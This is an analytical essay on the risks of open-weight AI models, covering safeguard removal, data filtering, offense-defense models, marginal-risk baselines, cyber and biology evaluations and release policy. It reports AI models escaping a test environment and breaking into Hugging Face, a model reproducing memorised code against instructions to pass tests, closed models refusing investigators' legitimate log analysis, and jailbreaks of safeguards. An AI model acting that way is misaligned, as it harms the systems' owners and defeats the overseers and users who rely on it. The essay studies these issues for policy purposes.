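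Neither case shows how often closed models' safeguards fail, or whether they fail less often than those of a well-protected open-weight model. A closed model's main advantage is that its provider can respond to a successful attack by changing the model, the filters or the agent software, and by searching its records for other victims. How much this helps depends on how many attacks the provider detects and how quickly it acts.

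The same control also prevents honest users from switching off a safeguard that blocks their work. Hugging Face had this problem when closed models refused to analyse its attack logs.

### Making refusals harder to remove

Nobody can add a safeguard to other people's copies of a model after its weights are released, so a developer who wants lasting protection has to build it into the weights beforehand, in a form that survives retraining.

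Researchers have tried to train finished models to resist later tampering, with poor results so far. According to Casper, who has worked on the problem, the best techniques withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. The UK AI Security Institute says an attacker can undo current methods within minutes, using only dozens of training examples.

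Such defences may stop somebody who gives up at the first obstacle, but they do little against a determined attacker, and it takes only one to upload the altered model for everyone else.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering the training data has worked better than adding defences after training. The UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford removed material related to biological hazards before training a model, instead of teaching the finished model not to discuss it. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as models with defences added later, and its general performance did not suffer significantly. Anthropic also found that filtering could reduce harmful abilities while keeping useful ones.

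This is probably because a model that refuses still has the knowledge, whereas filtering prevents a model from acquiring it. An attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the filtered model, which takes more data, more computing and some understanding of the subject.

In the earlier formula for the effort needed to misuse an open-weight model, $\min(t/K,\,c)$, filtering raises $c$, the effort of getting around the safeguards by retraining. If filtering makes retraining ten times harder, the misuser in the accompanying example needs 200 hours instead of 20. Misusing a model with private weights would still take 150 times as long, because the misuser would need 30,000 hours to find a prompt that defeats the safeguards.

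A training set may contain a large part of the public web, and any automatic filter for dangerous material will miss some dangerous documents and remove some harmless ones. Researchers also don't understand well which data produce which abilities. Removing knowledge that would help a terrorist may also deprive a vaccine researcher of it. A filtered model can presumably still make some use of dangerous material that a user puts into the prompt.

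### What filtering did for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's release Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, as the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities kept rising with the amount of training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security-related text in a broad collection of training data and to a set of security exercises among the model's practice tasks. Moonshot removed both from the training of the public version and kept the general coding tasks.

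It then compared the public version with one trained without these cuts. The test used flaws recently disclosed in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an exploit that gave it control. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives results for two other open-weight models.

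| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model is still far better at writing exploits than its predecessor, Kimi K3. Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth.

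According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is a lower bar than making the model harmless, and a stricter developer might have removed more of its hacking ability. The test measured only what the model could do as released, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the lost 9.5 points.

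The effect may also be modest because of the kind of ability involved. Making a biological weapon requires specialised facts, which a filter can look for, whereas writing an exploit draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that can read a large program, understand how it fails and repair it already has most of the skills needed to attack that program. If this explanation is right, filtering will protect better against biological misuse than against hacking. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it, since Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training and started from a model that could already solve a third of the tasks.

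### Keeping part of the model back

A developer could also try to separate dangerous abilities from the rest of the model. In Anthropic's July 2026 reply to the open letter, Amodei named recent research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but he gave no results. Modular training is generally meant to confine particular knowledge or skills to their own part of the weights. A developer could then presumably publish a model without its virology module, for instance, and give the complete version only to approved laboratories.

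Unlike filtering, this would let the developer train only one model. It would work only if the dangerous knowledge stays out of the shared part. If some leaks in, publishing that part releases it too, and an attacker may need only a little fine-tuning to recover the rest.

Casper describes another arrangement, in which the developer publishes some layers of a model and runs the others on its own computers. Users could adapt the public layers but would need the developer's service to get an answer, so the developer could still monitor use and close accounts. Researchers have yet to make such split models secure, efficient and competitive with ordinary ones. Users would also lose much of the appeal of open weights, since they couldn't run the model offline or keep it unchanged indefinitely.

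Outsiders often can't tell which of these defences a developer has used. Casper and his colleagues examined recent, popular open-weight models and found little consistent information about what the developers had done to make them safe. Without this information, researchers can't connect a developer's choices with the harm that follows or learn which safeguards last.

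## Who gains more when anyone can run a capable model

People who use a model to attack others exploit flaws outside the model, such as those in a company's software, a bank's identity checks, or the human immune system. Publishing the weights gives the same tool to the people who defend these targets. Whether defenders gain as much as attackers depends largely on how fast they can fix the flaws, which varies enormously between targets.

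### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research aids misuse more than it aids protection against misuse. Seger and colleagues later applied their questions to model weights. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, research helps only attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have worked it out themselves. A government weapons laboratory may learn nothing new from a paper, and a vandal may not be able to follow it.

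Publishing a capable model probably enables less skilled people to do more harm than publishing a paper does. Readers of a paper have to turn the method into working code or a laboratory procedure on their own, whereas a model can explain the method, write the code and correct the user's mistakes.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that publishing software vulnerabilities often favours defence, but that AI researchers had adopted this conclusion without checking that it applied to their own field. Rescorla would have disputed the claim about software, but the warning to AI researchers doesn't depend on it. A software company can write a patch once and copy it to every customer for almost nothing, but weaknesses in the human immune system can't be fixed that way.

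Social systems are also hard to patch. If a new model can imitate anyone's voice from a short recording, a bank that identifies customers by voice can switch to another check within months. But families who trust a familiar voice on the phone have to learn about the trick one by one.

### More searching on both sides

Capable models let both sides search for flaws much harder than before. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled what happens when attackers and defenders increase their efforts together. In their model, a system has $N$ equally findable flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them at random and the defender independently finds $D$. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number is

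$$\text{usable flaws}=A\times\frac{N-D}{N}$$

If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 usable ones, because two small searches rarely overlap. If each side finds 50, the number rises to 25. It falls back to 9 when each finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. As both sides find more flaws, the attacker gains until each has found half of them, and the defender gains after that.

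Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along only part of its eastern border before the Second World War. Germany went around them. A complete wall is far more than twice as useful as half a wall, so France might have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

In some contests, the defender never gains the advantage, however much both sides invest. When a ship fires missiles at incoming missiles and each shot has a fixed chance of missing, doubling the number on both sides doubles the number of hits on the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that defenders are sure to benefit eventually if they can cover every route of attack and covering a route actually blocks it.

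Software may not meet either condition. If flaws vary in difficulty as widely as the density $K/\varepsilon$ implies, there are always rarer ones left to find. The expected number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed is then $K\ln\frac{D+A}{D}$, where $A$ and $D$ are now hours of searching. If both search equally long, this is about $0.7K$, or 3.5 flaws if $K=5$, whether each searches for a thousand hours or a million. Under Anderson's assumptions, extra searching by both sides therefore favours neither.

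Finding a flaw blocks an attack only if someone also repairs it. The table extends Garfinkel and Dafoe's model to defenders who repair only some of the flaws they find. The last column uses a repair rate of 26%, the share of actively exploited flaws that organisations in Verizon's study fully fixed.

| Flaws each side finds (out of 100) | Usable if defenders repair all they find | Usable if they repair half | Usable if they repair 26% |
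|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 43.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 68.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 74 |

As attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws, the attackers' position keeps improving unless defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find. The slow repairs after Project Glasswing found thousands of flaws are therefore a bad sign.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that defenders benefit when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. This is a good argument for wide access. If most attackers use one popular open-weight model, a company that runs the same model on its own code will find many of the flaws the attackers would. But the company still has to search first and fix what it finds, and attackers can retrain the model or run it longer to find different flaws.

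### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of a defender using an open-weight model is Hugging Face's response to the OpenAI models that broke into its systems between 9 and 13 July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the company's servers process uploads. The models stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, counts about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

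Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion. Investigators first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with closed models, which CBS News identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. This required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

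The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. According to Hugging Face, this let them do in hours what would usually take days. It also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data inside the company.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models let them work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models. In its own disclosure, the company is more cautious. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready before an incident, and adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

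Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack had been carried out by its own closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had been testing with reduced refusals and without its usual filters. The attacking models had few restrictions even though they were not open-weight, while the defenders' first choice of model had many. Open weights let both defenders and criminals avoid such restrictions.

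A closed provider can instead relax its filters for defenders whose identity it has verified. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the attack. Checking identities keeps the unrestricted model away from most criminals, but a defender needs approval before an emergency and still has to send sensitive logs to the provider.

In an opinion piece for CEPA, a policy research centre, the consultant Brian Williamson takes the incident as proof that AI defence matches AI offence when safety filters don't get in the way. That claims too much, because GLM-5.2 helped to reconstruct an attack that Hugging Face had already detected, and by then the intruders had stolen credentials. Williamson argues more convincingly that sophisticated attackers will get capable models whatever the rules, so policymakers should ask whether defenders can get them too. But this applies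 better to governments and organised criminals than to less skilled people, who may be able to carry out an attack only if they can download a capable model for free.

The incident also shows how much repair times differ within software. Hugging Face could fix the two weaknesses on its own servers without waiting for anyone. But OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog product that customers install on their own machines. JFrog released a new version, whose notes credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities (Willison, 2026), and each customer then had to install it. OpenAI says the incident showed that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without the source code, so keeping the code secret may not have given other companies much extra time.

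### Amodei's argument about biology

In Anthropic's reply to the July open letter, Amodei gave biology as his main example of a field where attackers might gain far more than defenders. He worried that a sufficiently capable model could quickly turn viruses into pandemic-level weapons using widely available materials. He argued that defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines.

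The first of those vaccines reached the public in December 2020, about a year after the outbreak began, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Disease spreads faster than that. If cases double every week, 100 infections become more than 400,000 in 12 weeks. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of patients.

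Other researchers have reached similar conclusions without focusing on AI. In *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (August 2025), Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, identify five broad asymmetries between biological attack and defence. They find that four of these, including the speed of spread, favour the attacker.

Amodei's argument also depends on who would carry out such an attack. Successful biological attacks are very rare. David Manheim, founder of a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do rarely have the expertise. Amodei fears that AI will give that expertise to people who are malicious but otherwise average. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*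 (2026), he says attacks probably won't happen as soon as they become possible. But he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with millions of casualties or more, once millions of people have had the ability for a few years.

### Replies to Amodei

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the world would get a warning before AI made bioterrorism far deadlier. Most bioterrorists have been inept, and the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. The essay argues that AI would make attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack that killed two people instead of one would frighten governments into banning open weights before anything worse happened.

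The best objection, which the essay itself raises, is that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that nobody may attempt one before AI makes them far more deadly. If attempts happen once every five years on average, and AI takes two years to go from doubling their effect to multiplying it by a thousand, there is a 67% chance of no attempt in those two years. But according to the essay, AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. At one attempt a year, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, falls to 14%.

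But a ban after the warning would stop only later releases, and the model that helped the first attacker would still be available. The warning is enough only if it comes while the published models are still too weak to help with a much larger attack.

Another reply is that defenders can act before a vaccine is ready. Someone building a virus from its genetic sequence may need to order DNA from a company, which can check the order against known dangerous sequences. A few companies can adopt such checks far more quickly than doctors can vaccinate billions of people. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* recommends making this screening mandatory and restricting access to data on dangerous pathogens. These measures work even if the attacker's model has no safeguards. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3% of biological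 design tools had any in 2025.

Screening helps only if attackers can't find a supplier who skips it. Air filtration and good masks could protect people from many airborne diseases at once, much as compiler checks stopped many stack overflows. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work, but by their reasoning broad measures like these offer the best hope of covering every route of attack. Governments would have to put them in place before an attack, because buildings take years to refit.

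Tabarrok (2023) argues more generally in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that new technologies seldom shift the balance between attack and defence. Part of the evidence is that death rates in conflict show no clear long-run trend. O'Keefe (2024) replies in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that deaths in conflict do not measure this balance. They also depend on how often people choose to fight, so they could stay level even if attack became much easier. A long record of wars between states is also a weak guide to what an individual could do with a new pathogen.

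### The trial with 153 novices

AI may help people much more with learning how to make a virus than with the laboratory work of making one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the largest experiment of its kind, with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to work through tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

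Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants received no instructions and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a common laboratory virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A higher share of people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

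Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is real evidence against the idea that a chatbot could turn anybody into a virologist in 2025, but it is weak evidence that AI made no difference. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

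The models are also old. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. Models have improved greatly since then, and people have more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. However, some things were easier in the trial than they would be for a real attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

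AI may help scientists more than novices. Scientists already have the practical skills that most participants in the trial lacked, so a model that supplies only knowledge could be more useful to them. According to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, the people behind the biological misuse of Claude in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm.

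### What equal access would need to produce equal benefit

Attackers and defenders who can run the same model benefit equally only if they also have similar skill, resources, speed and freedom to act.

Hugging Face had engineers who could run a large model and judge its answers during an attack. A small hospital can download the same weights but may have nobody who knows how to use them. Attackers vary in skill too, but unskilled attackers can fail many times, while a single successful attack may badly harm a hospital. Better models should narrow this gap if they can do defensive work with less supervision.

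Running a model costs money, and attackers can choose where to spend theirs. Suppose 100 companies can each afford 100 hours of searching with the model, and one attacker can afford 1,000. Together the companies have ten times the attacker's budget, but the attacker can spend all 1,000 hours on one company, which could afford only 100 hours itself. If all the companies use the same program and share their results, they have the advantage, because they have searched that program for a total of 10,000 hours. Wide access therefore helps defenders most when they are protecting the same thing.

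Open weights free defenders from a provider's filters, but not from other requirements. A company still has to test its patches, and a vaccine developer still needs volunteers and a regulator's approval. Attackers can release a pathogen without meeting such requirements or knowing how far it will spread.

Unequal speed is the hardest problem to solve with a better model. Suppose that finding a flaw takes $s$ days without AI and that a model makes both sides $m$ times as fast. Attackers then need another $a$ days to prepare an attack, and defenders need $r$ days to repair the flaw everywhere. If both start together, the period of exposure is

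$$\left(\frac{s}{m}+r\right)-\left(\frac{s}{m}+a\right)=r-a$$

The search time cancels, as $\lambda$ does in Anderson's model, but the difference between repair time and attack time remains. If a patch takes 30 days to reach users, as in the earlier race to find a single flaw, and an exploit takes one day to write, the gap is 29 days. In biology, if an attack took six months to prepare and a vaccine took two years to develop and distribute, the gap would be 18 months. These figures are illustrative, and defenders might not know which pathogen to prepare for.

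Defenders can close the gap by speeding up repairs or by starting at least $r-a$ days earlier. A developer can give them a month's head start on software by letting them use a model before publishing its weights. A head start of 18 months would be much harder to arrange, because other developers may publish equally capable models in the meantime.

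## How much risk a release adds to what already exists

If an equally capable model is already available for download, a developer who keeps a new one private protects hardly anyone. Many risk assessments therefore estimate a release's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what already exists. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave an early statement of the idea in 2024. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) writes that it has since become central to many analyses, but warns that the results can mislead because assessors first have to agree on what would happen without the release.

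### Four baselines

Suppose 10% of moderately skilled people who attempt some harmful task succeed without AI. With the best existing open-weight model, 30% succeed. The best closed model would raise this to 50%, but only one person in five can get past its safeguards, and the rest use the open-weight model instead. A developer plans to publish a model with which 40% would succeed.

| What people have already | Success before the release | Success after it | Added by the release |
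|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Existing open-weight models | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Existing open-weight models and a closed model with imperfect safeguards | 34% | 42% | 8 points |
| A stolen copy of the closed model | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The third row is usually the most realistic, but its result depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. The release would add nothing if everyone could get past them and 10 points if nobody could. Better safeguards on closed models therefore increase the marginal risk of open-weight ones.

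The last row applies only to the thief and anyone the thief shares the weights with. A government that stole a closed model and kept it secret would gain nothing from a weaker published one, but everyone else still would. If the thief posted the weights online, later releases of weaker models would add nothing for anyone. If there is a 10% chance of that happening soon, the expected addition in the third row falls only from 8 points to 7.2. The possibility of theft is therefore a poor reason to treat weights as already public, though it is a good reason to guard them.

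How much a release appears to add depends on the baseline. In Moonshot's tests, the released Kimi K3.1 Pro model wrote exploits far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, but slightly worse than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model. Compared with DeepSeek's model, the release added no exploit-writing ability.

### How small additions accumulate

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5 points, and ten developers in turn publish models that each add 3. Success rises from 10% to 40% without anyone breaking the rule. If $R_i$ is the risk after release $i$, the total rise is just the sum of the additions:

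$$R_n-R_0=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-R_{i-1})$$

When two developers are about to publish similar models, each can defend its release by truthfully saying that it will make little difference, even though the risk would stay lower if neither published.

Measuring every release against a fixed date would show the whole 30-point rise, but the tenth developer's figure would include the risk added by the other nine. Stopping the tenth release would prevent only 3 of those points, so marginal risk is the right measure for one developer deciding about one model. A government that makes rules for all developers should look at the total, since its rules could prevent all of it. In practice, no government has authority over every developer, and most of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

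### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used several of these baselines to assess gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and compared it with closed and open-weight models.

Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model, on questions about troubleshooting and practical know-how in biological work. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

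The near-expert answers gpt-oss gives are a large addition compared with having no model, but a small one compared with what the two Chinese models already offered. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier, and it published the weights. That judgement is reasonable for one release, but it relied on other developers having already published similar models, and small additions can accumulate when releases are justified this way.

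### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The non-profit SaferAI tested it on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in capability, and it refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI could not complete that part of the comparison.

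SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". Someone who wants to misuse a model may get more help from a slightly weaker one that cooperates than from a stronger one that refuses. However, SaferAI's result doesn't show how well Claude's refusals would hold up against someone who worked hard to get around them, and the marginal risk of GLM-5.2 depends partly on that.

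The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, got more mixed results. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but seemed more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. This resistance does little to stop someone who runs the model privately and can remove its safeguards.

### Tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

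CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. The security company Irregular tested Kimi K3 on a separate set of multi-stage attacks, described in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It later used the same attacks to test GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

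| Model | Average steps completed in the simulated network | Irregular's multi-stage attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 of 32 | None solved |
| Kimi K3 | 17 of 32 | First success by an open-weight model |
| GLM-5.3 | | 3 of 13 solved at least once |
| Leading closed models | 28.5 of 32 | 9 of 10 solved by GPT-6 Astra, in a similar but not identical test |

A model with a low average score can still succeed occasionally. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. At a one-in-ten success rate, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts would be riskier for an attacker against a real company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

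Kimi K3 was weaker at writing exploits. The two institutes tested it on 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. It never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 flaws on average.

GLM-5.3 did much better on the same benchmark when Anthropic tested it. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. On another Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 had solved. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, but Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 was a real advance on earlier open-weight models.

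A model's high score may partly reflect code it remembers from training. In a different Irregular test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular found remembered code had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular forbade it. This kind of memory would be less help to an attacker searching for flaws in unfamiliar private software. Closed models also use it, so it complicates comparisons between open and closed models without clearly favouring either.

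### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model trails closed models by finding an older closed model with about the same score and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. This comparison covered only hacking. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

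Newer estimates are mostly in the same range. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking ability (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). The US standards agency NIST, which includes CAISI, put the same model only about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

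The researcher Sebastian Raschka compared the general ability of models released up to December 2026. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary, puts open-weight models mostly two to six months behind closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the smallest lag listed. When its weights came out, it matched a version of Claude released 64 days earlier. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and that version of Claude was 93 days old. The lag is therefore shortest on release day and grows until the next open-weight release.

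The estimated gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private, but only four to six months on public ones. Open-weight developers may be training on material that resembles the public tests, in which case the shorter estimates understate the gap.

Hardware requirements widen the gap for people who want to run a model privately. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On a general index, the best open-weight model that fits on one chip scores 23 points below the best overall. A criminal can rent computers or use a hosting company instead, but that costs money and may leave records.

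### Time for defenders to prepare

AISI argues that the lag gives defenders who can use the best closed models time to act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. They can find and fix flaws in their own systems and improve their general security.

In the earlier illustration, defenders needed a head start of 29 days to patch software and 18 months to develop and distribute a vaccine. A head start of four to seven months is more than enough for the patch but far too short for the vaccine. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields.

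The lag may also shrink. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind Firefox, estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open-weight models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. This extrapolation is fragile because following a leader is easier than overtaking one. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, expects "perpetual catch-up" because closed developers keep making new kinds of work possible. Epoch AI's figures for general ability don't show the gap shrinking. It was about three months in October 2025 and about four in May 2026.

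A head start also helps only if defenders use it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at writing browser exploits less than five months later. By September, Anthropic's public ledger listed only a small share of the findings as fixed. Even if the ledger missed many repairs, a large share of the known flaws were probably still unfixed when the head start ended.

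Some flaws also appear after the head start has ended. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. An earlier search with a better closed model would have helped only if it had found those particular flaws and Mozilla had shipped the fixes.

### Four approaches to release

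Testing before release has support on both sides of the debate. OpenAI did it voluntarily for gpt-oss, and Amodei wants governments to require it. The best objection is that tests may miss a danger. In February 2026, according to Zhang, the machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic said that even after extensive tests it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If tests miss a danger in a closed model, the company can still withdraw it.

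Under staged release, a developer offers the model as a service or to selected users before publishing the weights. Seger and colleagues favour versions of this approach, as does *Beyond the Binary*, and some Chinese companies already use it. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

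But a two-week stage may be too short to change the outcome. Anthropic later bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards with fairly simple techniques. The British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 only four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Longer delays don't necessarily mean more safety work. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the research firm RedMonk found developers are waiting longer to publish weights, but increasingly for commercial reasons.

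Many large companies have adopted capability thresholds. If a model passes a set level of ability, for instance at helping with biological weapons, the company must add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model. An absolute threshold avoids the problem of small additions because it doesn't move when a competitor publishes a model. But it binds only the company that adopts it, so, as *Beyond the Binary* observes, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview delayed public access to similar exploit-writing ability by only a few months.

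Others want no special restriction on open weights. The signatories of the July open letter prefer protections tied to demonstrated harms, and Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, wants developers to open the most advanced abilities as widely as possible. Marginal risk supports their view when similar weights are already public, since a restriction would then burden honest users and hardly slow criminals. It supports their view much less when a model is clearly ahead of all other open-weight models. By the time anyone demonstrates harm from such a model, its developer can no longer recall it. Z.ai's delay suggests that even committed supporters of openness see a case for some caution.

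### US policy in 2026

American policy on open weights has concentrated more on competition with China than on marginal risk. According to *Beyond the Binary*, a senior White House adviser wanted the United States to lead the world in open-weight AI in 2025, when no enforceable federal rules specifically covered the release of weights. In late July 2026, less than a week after Kimi K3 appeared, the White House accused Chinese companies of illicit distillation, which means training a model on answers from someone else's model. It suggested it might impose sanctions or ban American companies from using Chinese models, according to @IT. These were apparently still threats when RedMonk published its analysis on 3 September.

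Such a ban would do little to reduce misuse. Criminals could still download the weights, while American companies that obeyed the law would lose a tool they use for ordinary work and defence. That loss could be large, because Chinese models accounted for 63% of companies' use of OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, in early July 2026, up from 4.5% in early 2025. A ban might still serve its other purpose by making distillation less profitable.

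American authorities mostly rely on testing and disclosure to address the risks. CAISI publishes assessments of leading Chinese models, though its report on GLM-5.2 came out a month after the model's weights were released. California requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risks. Zhang notes that a 2024 US government report recognised restricting the release of the most advanced weights as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that governments have no clear procedure for deciding when to do so.
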